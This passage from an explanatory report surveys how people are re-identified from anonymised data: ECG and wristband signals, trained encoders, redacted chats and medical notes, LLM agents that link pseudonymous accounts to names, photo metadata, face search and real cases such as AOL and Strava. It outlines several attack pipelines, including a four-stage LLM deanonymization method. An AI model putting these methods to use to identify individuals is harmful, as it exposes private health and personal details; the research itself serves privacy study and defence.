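Knowing other facts about Helen helps more. If the file also gives sex, year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, perhaps 400 of the million people match her on all three, and the expected number of false matches falls from 1,000 to 0.4. A body signal that is useless for searching a whole country can therefore work very well for telling a few hundred people apart, and an employer with 200 staff has no more candidates than that to begin with.

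### When the target may not be in the file

Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, simulated an attacker with less information than is usually assumed. The attacker had samples from only some of the people in the data and did not know who else was in it, so the model had to identify those people and reject the rest. The data came from five public ECG datasets, which together covered just over 100 people, many of them heart patients.

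The main result was 85% accuracy. At the best confidence threshold, the model wrongly matched 15.6% of outsiders to a known person and rejected 12.8% of the people it should have identified. At a looser threshold, it wrongly matched 40.5% of outsiders. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 86% for an attacker with full access to the public data and 74% for one with only partial knowledge.

These error rates would cause serious problems in a search where most people are outsiders. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 unnamed ECGs and named samples for 20 of the people. The model would attach a name to at most 17 of the 20, and also to about 153 of the other 980, so nine out of ten names would be wrong. A wrong name can harm the person it belongs to, since an employer might attribute a stranger's heart disease to Helen.

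The test was still easier than a real attack in one respect, because the attacker's samples came from the same datasets as the targets. The attacker didn't have to match a hospital ECG with one recorded years later by a different device.

### Slices from the same recording

A test can also make a method look better than it is by taking the attacker's sample from the same recording the method is supposed to find. *Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) used wristband data from 15 people, recorded for about 36 minutes each while they rested, watched funny videos or did a stressful task. The wristband measured pulse, sweating, skin temperature and movement.

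For each person, the researchers cut a short sample from the middle of a recording and discarded the data immediately next to it. Their program then divided everyone's remaining data into slices of the same length and looked for the one closest to the sample. It compared them using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one signal in time to fit the other as closely as possible. The method needs no training, and it identified all 15 people from 16-second samples.

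The program worked best after the researchers had shrunk the data by a factor of 1,000, to roughly one value per sensor every 16 seconds, so it did not rely on the fine shape of the pulse. A short sample probably matched because skin temperature and sweating change slowly, so a person's readings resemble those from a few minutes earlier. Helen's readings would be different on another day. The experiment shows that someone with a small piece of a recording can find the rest of it, but not that they could find recordings from last year.

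Lange and colleagues also got perfect results on 10,000 synthetic people, using samples of about nine minutes. The search took around two minutes on a single processor core, so the computing power needed would not stop an attacker. But software generated all 10,000 from the data of the original 15 people, and synthetic data of this kind cannot reproduce the full variety of 10,000 real bodies. The researchers argue that the synthetic people were, if anything, harder to tell apart because their signals were more alike.

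They then tested the program with some targets missing from the file. With the right cut-off for distance, it still made no mistakes. The researchers chose that cut-off using the correct answers, which a real attacker would not have.

### Different days and everyday movement

Accuracy usually falls when the two recordings come from different sessions. In one pulse study that Shao and colleagues summarise, accuracy was 98% within a single session but 87% across two. In their own tests on 26 people, who wore the band while resting, walking and talking, the system identified the wearer from four seconds of data 88% of the time. Models trained only on people at rest failed once the wearer moved. Training on a mixture of activities made the models more reliable, and a watch company can easily do that because its customers wear their watches all day.

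People may be easier to identify from their movements than from their pulse. In *Activity-Free User Identification Using Wearables Based on Vision Techniques*, Sanchez Guinea, Heinrich and Mühlhäuser (2022) identified 23 people from their wrist movements with about 95% accuracy as they went about their usual routines. The participants did not have to walk or make any particular gesture.

WristPrint, a 2021 study, is a larger and more realistic test, with 190,078 hours of raw motion data from 353 people. A neural network compared short segments of an unnamed recording with segments from a known person, and the software combined the results into one score for the whole recording. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) reports that a single day of data was enough to re-identify people with 96% accuracy. Kumar also worked on WristPrint. The 2026 paper also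 reports that other researchers have recognised people from fewer than ten steps.

Some researchers already treat raw movement data as identifying. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson’s disease* describes recordings that the University of Bristol holds. The dataset's open files leave out the wrist movements because the team considers the risk of re-identification proven, and researchers must apply to see them. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to submit plans for sharing their data. Nebeker and colleagues argue that the agency did not anticipate that raw movement data could identify people, and that its policy gives no guidance on measuring the risk.

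Some of this accuracy may come from the sensor rather than the body. Motion chips have tiny manufacturing differences. *Experimental Identification of Smartphones Using Fingerprints of Built-In Micro-Electro Mechanical Systems (MEMS)* describes earlier work that distinguished chips with precision and recall above 87%, after training on at least 30 seconds of vibration. If each volunteer always wears the same watch, a model could learn to recognise the watch. An attacker could still match Helen's records while she kept the same watch, but the match might fail after she replaced it.

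### Coarse activity records

*Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested device makers' argument that activity data poses no risk once it has been aggregated. The study used data from 14,451 people in two rounds of a US health survey, who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week. The researchers reduced the data to one total for every 20 minutes, which is much less detailed than a per-minute step count. They trained a model on the totals from Monday to Wednesday, then tested whether it could identify the same people from their Thursday and Friday totals.

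The model also received each person's age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. Using these six facts and the activity data, it matched about 95% of adults, so that figure does not show how revealing activity data is by itself. The results for the 4,720 adults in the first survey show how much the six facts contributed.

| Data available to the model | Adults correctly matched |
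|---|---|
| 20-minute activity totals alone | 6% |
| Activity totals, age and sex | 32% |
| The six facts alone | 81% |
| The six facts and one activity total per day | 87% |
| The six facts and 20-minute activity totals | 95% |

Activity totals alone identified about 280 of the 4,720 adults, whereas random guessing would be expected to identify one. Even coarse totals differ enough between people to identify some of them, most likely because daily routines differ, but far too little to identify most. The totals were useful mainly for telling apart the few people who shared all six facts. Those facts were unusually good at identifying people because the file was small. In the whole country, many people would share each combination.

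The gap between this 6% and WristPrint's 96% is consistent with waveforms being easier to trace to a person than summaries. The comparison is rough, because the sensors were worn on different parts of the body and WristPrint's search covered far fewer people.

Na and colleagues also ran a test in which a quarter of the records belonged to people who were not in the model's training data. The model was still right for 90.5% of adults, counting cases where it correctly found no match. The researchers expected accuracy to drop substantially if more of the people were missing from the training data.

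### What a trained model reveals about its training data

A company may share a model trained on recordings without releasing the recordings. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Membership alone can be sensitive because, for example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with heart failure, anyone in the training set has heart failure.

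*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can tell if a person's data was used to train an encoder, a model that turns raw signals into vectors for other software to use. The researchers trained four kinds of encoder on each of five ECG datasets. In the strongest attack, the attacker already has an ECG of the target and the vectors of some people known to be in the training set. The attacker runs the target's ECG through the encoder, averages the resulting vectors, and measures the distance from that average to the five closest known members. If the distance is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target was in the training set too. The researchers set the threshold so that the attack should wrongly flag only 1% of people outside the training set.

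For two of the four encoders, this attack detected every member it was tested on in two small datasets, one of them from heart-failure patients. It detected only 30–35% of members in a dataset on irregular heart rhythms and 26–28% in the largest dataset. Some attackers might see only a single score for each piece of ECG, such as how well the model reconstructs it. A simple cut-off on such a score detected at most 14% of members in the largest dataset.

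The perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem. The two small datasets had 15 people each, and the researchers divided them into three groups to build, calibrate and test the attack, so each score depends on a handful of people. The outsiders also came from other datasets, recorded with different equipment. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may therefore have detected the equipment or the hospital instead of the person. Revealing that someone's ECG came from a heart-failure study would still be harmful, but it would not prove that the model had memorised that person's data.

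### Whether vectors can replace recordings

A company could also delete the recordings and keep or share only the vectors. If two recordings of one person produce similar vectors, someone could match the vectors just as they could match the recordings, even though nobody can read a diagnosis from a list of several hundred numbers.

Brain scans are a useful comparison because researchers have tested whether scans taken months or years apart can be matched to the same person. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) used five public encoders to turn two sets of scans into vectors. For each scan, the researchers found the most similar vector among all the others and checked whether it came from the same person.

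| | 150 people | 69 people |
|---|---|---|
| Most revealing encoder | 92% | 99% |
| Least revealing encoder | 14% | 78% |
| Random guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Nobody had trained these encoders to recognise people. Four of the five had learned general features of images, and the fifth, which was the least revealing, had learned to outline organs. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs still matched 82% of the scans in the larger group. Brain anatomy is distinctive and fairly stable, so an accurate description of someone's brain will tend to identify them.

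The vectors also revealed the person's sex, with up to 95.5% accuracy. The encoder that was worst at matching people was among the better ones at revealing sex, with at least 86% accuracy, so a company that chose it to prevent matching would still disclose information about each patient's sex.

These percentages do not apply directly to watches, because a pulse changes far more from minute to minute than a brain does in a year, and because every scan in the experiment had at least one true match. But Bajar and colleagues show that converting a recording into a vector does not by itself anonymise it. A company would have to measure how well its own vectors can be matched to people before claiming that they are anonymous.

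### Does a match identify anyone?

Matching two unnamed records to the same person doesn't reveal that person's name. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI research*, think discussions of risk often blur this distinction. They propose the term "pseudo-reidentification" for cases where software finds a pattern unique to one person but has nothing to connect it with a name. They apply the term to most of the research on body signals, including studies that recognised people from ECGs with 91–100% accuracy and from continuous glucose monitor readings with about 87% accuracy.

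Open medical data helps researchers develop treatments, and a hospital that treated every ECG as being as identifying as a fingerprint might stop sharing its data. Hallaj and colleagues think outsiders are very unlikely to re-identify participants, because usually only the original investigators hold the list of names. They work on a project that shares diabetes data openly, which gives them both experience with the question and a stake in it.

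A member of the public who downloads an ECG file and has no other recordings cannot identify the person by comparing recordings. Many companies can make that comparison. A smartwatch maker, for example, holds its customers' recordings along with their names and payment details. If it obtains a research file without names, it can compare the file with those recordings. It also knows its customers' ages, sexes and addresses, which would remove most of the false matches that such a large search produces.

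Na and colleagues describe a similar scenario involving an employer. Staff join a wellness programme in return for cheaper health insurance, and the employer receives their activity data under their names. A health-care provider then shares a file with activity data, demographic details and medical records, but no names. The employer could match the activity and demographic data in the two sets of records to learn an employee's diagnoses. The researchers only simulated this by matching record numbers within the survey, and did not report a case of an employer doing it.

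An attacker without a customer database can get named samples from other sources. Lange and colleagues list workouts that users publish, leaks from cloud storage, stolen devices and intercepted Bluetooth connections. The attacker may also work for the company that promised to keep the data anonymous.

Even without a name, a match could link Helen's prescriptions in one file to her advertising ID in another. Hallaj and colleagues regard pseudo-reidentification as a concern because only the name is missing, and somebody may supply it later. Helen can change her phone number or email address after a leak, but not her heartbeat. If her ECG stays similar enough, a hospital recording made under her name in 2036 could identify one that a researcher released without her name in 2026. Most of the studies that Chikwetu and colleagues reviewed left little or no time between recordings, so they don't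 show how often this would work after ten years.

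## Can messages, health notes and photos be traced after names are removed?

Writing is easier to trace than most body signals because people mention facts about their lives, and other records of the same facts often include their names. For example, a stranger can look up Helen's race results on the web, but not her heartbeat.

Deleting Helen's chats from a released file would solve the problem, but nobody could learn from them. Companies and hospitals often redact text instead, masking or replacing the words most likely to identify someone.

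### What redaction leaves in the text

Suppose Helen writes to her assistant: "I'm Helen Marsh. I do the accounts for a firm in Duluth that repairs lake freighters. I ran the 10K on 13 June in 54 minutes and my knee has hurt ever since. My sister says rest, but she's getting divorced and worries about everything."

Most redaction software catches phone numbers and email addresses with fixed patterns, and uses a model to mark the names of people, places and organisations. It would mask "Helen Marsh", "Duluth" and probably "13 June". The remaining text would show that the writer does the accounts for a company that repairs cargo ships on the Great Lakes, and that she finished a 10-kilometre race in 54 minutes. Few towns have such a company, and race organisers publish finishing times next to names.

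Her job, her sister's divorce and her race time are all quasi-identifiers here, but they aren't in labelled table columns, and she could have phrased each one in dozens of ways. This makes k-anonymity hard to apply to text, because the publisher would first have to find every such fact.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists occupation, location, family relationships and a patient's history over time as details that can leave sensitive facts in medical records recoverable after redaction. It also notes that redaction works less well for some demographic groups.

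Redaction also leaves writing style intact, though the scaling law by Rocher and colleagues suggests that style alone identifies few people once there are more than about 1,000 candidates. The content of a text is usually more revealing than its style. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022) reports that models picked the right person out of 720,000 even when a document seemed to contain no personal information. But those documents were biographies, which contain far more facts about a person than most chats do.

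Software can also miss the names themselves. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of medical records found only 39% of the names in a different collection of nursing notes. Simpler tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%. A hospital therefore has to test a tool on its own notes instead of relying on the tool's accuracy elsewhere.

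### Twelve redaction tools compared

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much redaction reduces the risk of identification. The researchers took real combinations of facts, such as birth date, occupation and state, from US census data and added an invented direct identifier, such as a name or phone number. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write the text of a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation that revealed these facts.

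After each tool had redacted the text, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to try to infer the facts again. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if its correct guesses would give an attacker more than a one-in-five chance of picking that person out of the US population. The table shows the percentage of people re-identified.

| Redaction tool | Facts stated plainly | Facts written in unusual ways | Facts only implied |
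|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio (Microsoft, open source) | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Azure (Microsoft, commercial) | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt by Anthropic | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

When the text stated facts plainly, the tools removed most of the direct identifiers, and most of the remaining risk came from combinations of other facts. Many tools also missed direct identifiers when the spelling or formatting was unusual. When the text only implied the facts, the average tool made little difference. Azure got good results, but it also deleted a lot of harmless text.

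Not all the tools worked as well in other languages as in English. In a test on a smaller set of texts, the share of people re-identified from plainly stated facts with Presidio was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish.

Staab and colleagues developed a more thorough method, in which one language model guesses facts about the writer and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. When Krčo and colleagues gave it the full list of facts to hide, re-identification based on plainly stated facts fell to 2%. When they gave it only five of the 15 types of fact, the figure was 44%. A company could use this method effectively if it knew in advance what might identify its users, but people can mention anything in a chat.

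These percentages overstate the risk for an average person, because the researchers chose people whose facts made them almost unique. They also calculated the chance of identifying someone but did not try to find anyone. But GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and newer models can probably infer more from the same hints.

### When the attacker already knows three facts

A friend or colleague may know enough about Helen to find her redacted chats and learn the rest of what they say. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They used patient descriptions from US medical exam questions and their own summaries of real ChatGPT conversations.

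The researchers split each record into single facts, chose three at random and reworded them. A search program then looked for the redacted record that best matched the three facts. The table shows how often it found the right record.

| Text | ChatGPT conversations | Patient descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 97% | 92% |
| Redacted by Azure's tool | 82% | 79% |
| Rewritten by Staab and colleagues' method | 65% | 54% |

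As in the phone-location studies, the attacker's facts came from the record itself, so they were always correct. A real colleague might know only things that Helen never told the assistant.

The study's best-known result is that 74% of the information was still available after Azure's tool had redacted the patient descriptions. By the same measure, only 85% was available from the unredacted text, partly because the search did not always find the right record. The 74% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because much of what remained was medical detail, which a tool for removing identifiers is supposed to keep. But Helen would still want to hide those details from an attacker who already knows the record is hers.

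### Rewriting instead of deleting

A language model can replace a revealing detail with a vaguer one. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) tested this on 127 prompts of the kind people send to chatbots. One user mentioned a master's degree from the Technical University of Berlin, a final grade of 1.2 and a particular scholarship. The model changed the university to "a German technical university" and the grade to "a very good final grade", so more people would fit the description.

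The rewriting model outperformed ordinary redaction most on trade secrets that were recognisable only from context, removing 89.9% of them compared with 3.1% for Presidio. A language model can often use the surrounding sentences to identify an ordinary-looking project name as confidential, which Presidio cannot do.

Rewriting can also remove details the chatbot needs. When one user asked for help with an error code, the model replaced the name of the software that had produced the error, so the chatbot could give only generic advice. Human reviewers found that rewriting seriously damaged the chatbot's answer in 18% of cases, compared with 22% for Presidio.

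Grötzner and Tippe used human reviewers and the rewriting model itself to check whether secrets remained, but nobody tried to identify the writers. The models they tried on an ordinary graphics card could not do the rewriting reliably, so they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs on Google's servers. If Helen did the same, she would have to send her original message to Google to hide parts of it from another company.

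### Hospital notes in New York

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested redaction on 222,949 real medical notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers with a widely used program, aiming to meet a US health-privacy standard that lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove.

The researchers then trained a small language model to infer six facts from each redacted note: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model identified sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. Sex is easy to infer when a note mentions pregnancy or a prostate.

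Redaction only slightly reduced how well the model could infer the borough. The AUC fell from 0.83 with the original notes to 0.78 with the redacted ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The diagnosis alone gave 0.59, because some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods. A hospital can't remove that clue without removing the medical content.

To identify a patient, the simulated attacker looked up everyone in the hospital's patient list who fitted the inferred facts and picked one at random. The chance of success is therefore:

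chance of identifying the patient = chance that the right patient is in the group ÷ number of people in the group

For example, if the group includes the right patient 34% of the time and contains 100 people, the chance of identifying the patient is 0.34%, or about one in 300. This was also the highest rate achieved. Always guessing the most common answer for each fact gave at most 0.0091%, so the notes made identification about 37 times more likely.

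An outsider would find this attack harder, because it requires a complete list of patients that includes when their notes were written and what insurance they had. Few people outside a hospital or insurer have one. Jiang and colleagues also estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 people if it applied to all Americans who live in cities, but attackers would need notes and complete lists for all of them.

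In other ways, the test made identification harder than it might be. It used a small model of a type that dates from 2018, and the model inferred only six broad facts. A person reading the note could also use unusual details, such as an accident reported in the local news.

### How language models link accounts to people

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, went further and tried to find the people behind accounts that did not show their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method needed a table of films, ratings and dates. The new method works on ordinary posts and has four stages:

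1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and lists details that could identify them, such as their city, profession and unusual hobbies.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each list into a vector, and software finds the candidates whose vectors are closest. This resembles the comparison of pulse recordings, except that the vectors represent the meaning of text.
3. **Reason.** A more capable model reads the closest candidates' details and chooses the most likely match, or none.
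4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how confident it is in each match, and the attacker discards those below a chosen level.

For Helen, the first stage might produce "accountant, ship repair, Great Lakes, runs 10K races, knee injury". The third stage could reject an accountant in Chicago who has never run, even if the search ranked that person first.

The researchers measured recall (the share of all targets the system identified correctly) and precision (the share of its guesses that were right). An attacker can usually increase precision by guessing less often, but this lowers recall.

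In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They gave it about 89,000 accounts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. Every profile had a matching account among them. The table shows the recall.

| Method | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, adapted from the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
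| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full system found about 445 of the 987 people (45%) and made four or five wrong matches. The exact figure is uncertain, since a separate test with the same number of candidates gave 33.0%. The older method did so badly partly because it could use only a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages, while the language models could use anything in the posts.

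At 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68.3% with 1,000 to 55.2% with 89,000. If the trend continued, it would be about 45% with a million, though nobody has tested that.

#### Searching the open web

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent a summary of each Hacker News user's posts, without direct identifiers, and let it search the web for the person with no prepared list of candidates. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, whereas a human investigator might have needed hours.

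The low cost matters more than the skill, because someone with a grudge could always have spent a weekend working out who wrote an anonymous post. At these prices, an employer could investigate 1,000 anonymous reviewers for at most $4,000.

The results also depended heavily on what people had written. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics on Reddit, but it named the wrong person for five others. It identified only nine of the 36 people who had asked for career advice there, probably because many wrote about software jobs in general terms.

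People who write more can be easier to trace. In one test, researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

#### Why these profiles were easier than most

The researchers needed to know people's identities to check their answers, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links. People who link their profiles are not trying to hide, and they probably reveal more about their work than someone who uses a false name to discuss an illness. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

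They also tested users who had not linked their accounts, by splitting each person's Reddit comments into two sets written a year apart. The system matched about a third of these users at 99% precision, choosing from 10,000 candidates. This test doesn't rely on people who had revealed their names, but one person's comments on one site are probably more alike than the posts of someone who deliberately keeps two accounts separate.

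Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to ordinary users, even if the recall does not. They estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find at least 9% of matchable people at 90% precision. This estimate is less secure than the others because the system would have to name a wrong person for no more than about one in a million targets who had no match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such targets, too few to show an error rate that low even if the system made no mistakes on them.

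Helen's chats probably reveal more than a forum account does, but that does not make them easier to trace, because an attacker can identify her only if something about her is also public. Hacker News users often have detailed professional profiles on the web, and Helen may not.

### The scientists Anthropic interviewed

In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews its AI had conducted about how people used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Two teams tried to identify the 125 scientists among the interviewees.

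Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected interviews with the 24 scientists who seemed to discuss published work and used language models with web search to look for the publications. The models returned seven matches with very high confidence. Li compared each interview with the matching publication and accepted six because details such as methods, timing and the people involved agreed. The seventh interview seemed to describe a paper that had not yet come out. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

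Only some of these six are identified people. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people, although other details in the interview might show which of them was speaking.

Lermen and colleagues later tried their own agent on 33 of the scientists who had talked about past research. It suggested names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct. In the other two cases, the interview contradicted the named person's academic record.

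The matches are plausible, but neither team had a list of true identities to check them against. Both relied on their own judgement, and Lermen and colleagues say the accuracy of the two attempts cannot be fully verified. The percentages also depend on which scientists are counted. The second team's nine matches are 27% of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, but 7% of all 125.

Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, which Helen doesn't do. But Li found that several interviewees had revealed themselves gradually as the AI asked follow-up questions. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, he said that people "may not fully realize what they have shared". An assistant that asks Helen about her knee, her job and her training could collect the same sort of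 details over several months.

Anthropic disputes that this was a failure of anonymisation. It told Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their interviews and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for another group of interviewees included a promise that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, which people could easily take to mean anonymity. Some scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills, so being identified could harm them.

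### Swiss court rulings

An earlier study, *Anonymity at Risk?* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2024), found much less risk. The researchers worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which removes people's names from its published rulings. They asked language models to name the people in 7,673 rulings from 2019. Two models identified the same person, and none identified anyone else. The researchers concluded that, for now, the risk was minimal in the vast majority of cases.

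The researchers also tested the models on Wikipedia biographies with the names removed, and the best models often identified the person. Training data contains a great deal about famous people but very little about most parties to a Swiss lawsuit.

The models did better on the rulings when the researchers gave them the right news articles. The researchers had matched seven rulings to people by hand and collected roughly 100 articles about each. Often no single article was enough, because one gave the person's age, another the town and a third the name. When software retrieved the relevant passages, GPT-4 could combine them to identify defendants.

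In the main test, the models could use only information learned in training. The agents that Li and Lermen and colleagues used in 2026 could search the web themselves, a step the Swiss team had done by hand. The Swiss study's conclusion may therefore no longer hold for cases that newspapers covered. It probably still holds for cases nobody wrote about, such as a dispute over a garden wall, because an agent cannot find a name that isn't online.

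Redaction had failed to hide some people's identities before these models existed. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that, over about a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after others had identified them as convicts.

### Hidden data in photos

Photos can reveal a person through the file, the face or the background, and removing the file name or caption affects none of these.

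Phones usually store the time, the camera model and often the exact coordinates inside each photo file. In December 2012 the magazine *Vice* published a photo of John McAfee, the software entrepreneur, who was avoiding the Belizean police. The file still contained the coordinates, which showed that he was in Guatemala.

This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because software can delete the hidden fields without changing the picture. Many social networks do this before showing a photo to other users. An original file sent by email usually keeps the fields, and so does the copy in Helen's photo library that her assistant reads.

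Photos still carry a trace of the camera after the fields are deleted. Tiny manufacturing differences make some pixels in a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others, which leaves a faint pattern in every picture the camera takes. In 2006 Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan showed that software could use this pattern to tell nine cameras apart. Someone with a few of Helen's named photos might be able to match them to unnamed ones from the same phone, though the heavy processing in modern phones can make the pattern less reliable.

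### Faces, and why blurring may not hide them

Face-search software compares vectors, much as an attacker can with pulse recordings. Faces are much more distinctive than pulses, and the web contains billions of face photos, many on pages that include the person's name.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face search on a database of 26.6 million photos in 2018. The best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches. Those photos were mostly clear portraits, so a blurred figure at the back of Helen's holiday picture would be harder to identify. The test also provides little evidence about people who are not in the database.

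Ordinary people can also search by face on PimEyes, a public website where they upload a photo and see other pages on which a similar face appears. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined PimEyes with camera glasses, a language model and people-search websites. They could look at a stranger and, in some cases, learn the person's name and home address within minutes. They did not release the software.

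Publishers often blur faces to prevent this, but a blurred face still contains some information. McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated photos of known people. The networks could then often recognise the same people in other obscured photos. As in most of the pulse studies, the networks only had to choose from a fixed list of people, but an employer who wanted to know which employees attended a protest would already have such a list.

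A solid black box over a face hides it completely but leaves the person's build, clothes and companions visible. *Faceless Person Recognition* (Oh et al., 2016) found that software could still recognise many people in social media photos with their faces hidden, using a few other tagged pictures of them. The software did worse when the pictures came from different occasions, partly because people had changed their clothes.

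### Guessing where a photo was taken

A model can also use the plants, buildings, road markings and signs in a photo to work out where it was taken. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, trained a model on street-level images from around the world. More than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the correct location, and it beat one of the best-known players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where such images were taken.

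Locating a photo to within 25 kilometres can identify the city but not the house. Later general-purpose models were much more precise. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photos of people in everyday surroundings, and it located 60% of them to within a mile. The sample was small and the model is now more than a year old, so the figure is only a rough guide to what current models can do.

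An attacker who works out where a photo was taken still has to link that place to a person. If the photo shows Helen's front garden, an attacker who finds the house can look up its owner in public property records, much as Krumm looked up drivers' addresses in a telephone directory. A photo of a beach in Florida shows only that somebody was there, unless Helen has mentioned the trip elsewhere.

Street layout and front garden design were among the most useful clues in the o3 test, and covering such features made the model less accurate. But Helen would have to notice these features before she could cover them, and most people who check a photo before sharing it look for a house number rather than details like the shape of the kerb.

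## How often are people re-identified outside research?

Researchers made most of the identifications described so far, and they usually stopped once they had shown that identification was possible. A few cases outside research affected people who had never volunteered for a test. These cases show what a person can lose, but they are a poor guide to how often re-identification happens, because most became public only when the person responsible chose to publish.

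### Weld, AOL, Strava and a priest

The oldest case is that of Governor Weld, whose hospital record Sweeney identified as part of her research. In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which insured Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers the records of about 135,000 patients. It removed names and addresses but left each patient's birth date, sex and full ZIP code. Sweeney matched these with the voter list to find Weld's record, then sent it to his office. Weld suffered no known harm, and the case influenced the US health-privacy standard, which now requires hospitals to shorten birth dates and ZIP codes.

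In August 2006 AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users for researchers. It replaced user names with numbers but left the searches unchanged. Two New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, using her searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. She confirmed that the searches were hers and agreed to be named. She had also searched for hand tremors and bipolar disorder, but she told the reporters that she looked up illnesses for her friends. So someone who identified her correctly could still have been wrong about her health. AOL withdrew the file and its chief technology officer left the company, but other people had already copied the data.

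Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map in November 2017 that merged about a billion activities into lines, without names or individual routes. Two months later Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that in Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, the lines traced the outlines of military bases. The map exposed only groups of soldiers, but a programmer then showed that uploading a made-up route through a base could bring up Strava's public ranking of the users who had run there. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned personnel in operational areas from using location features on their devices.

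The priest's case shows the most obvious harm to one person. In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercial location data that identified phones only by codes. It found a phone that regularly appeared at the headquarters of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops and at a residence for its staff, and linked it to the conference's general secretary through places such as his family's lake house. The data showed that Grindr, a gay dating app, had been used on the phone, and that the phone had been in gay bars. The priest resigned just before the article appeared. He returned to parish work the following year and sued Grindr in 2024. A colleague could attack Helen's phone record in a similar way, using a name and a few known places.

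### Cases from 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported on a free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations, which a data broker had supplied with advertising IDs instead of names. The journalists identified some of the phones' owners by tracing their movements between home and work.

Three months later Le Monde used Strava to track bodyguards of the American, French and Russian presidents. The guards had left their profiles public, so Le Monde didn't need to re-identify anyone. Their runs also revealed which hotels the presidents would use.

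In July 2025, journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had created links to share the conversations and ticked a box that let search engines list them, though many probably didn't realise what that meant. The shared pages left out the account holder's name, but TechCrunch found one user's LinkedIn profile from the details in a request to rewrite a CV. OpenAI removed the option within days.

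Na and colleagues described how an employer could match staff fitness data from wearables to medical records. *'Deidentified' Health Data Not So Deidentified After All* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case in which an employer learns that a woman has HIV. She would find it very hard to discover that this had happened.

### The case that de-identification mostly works

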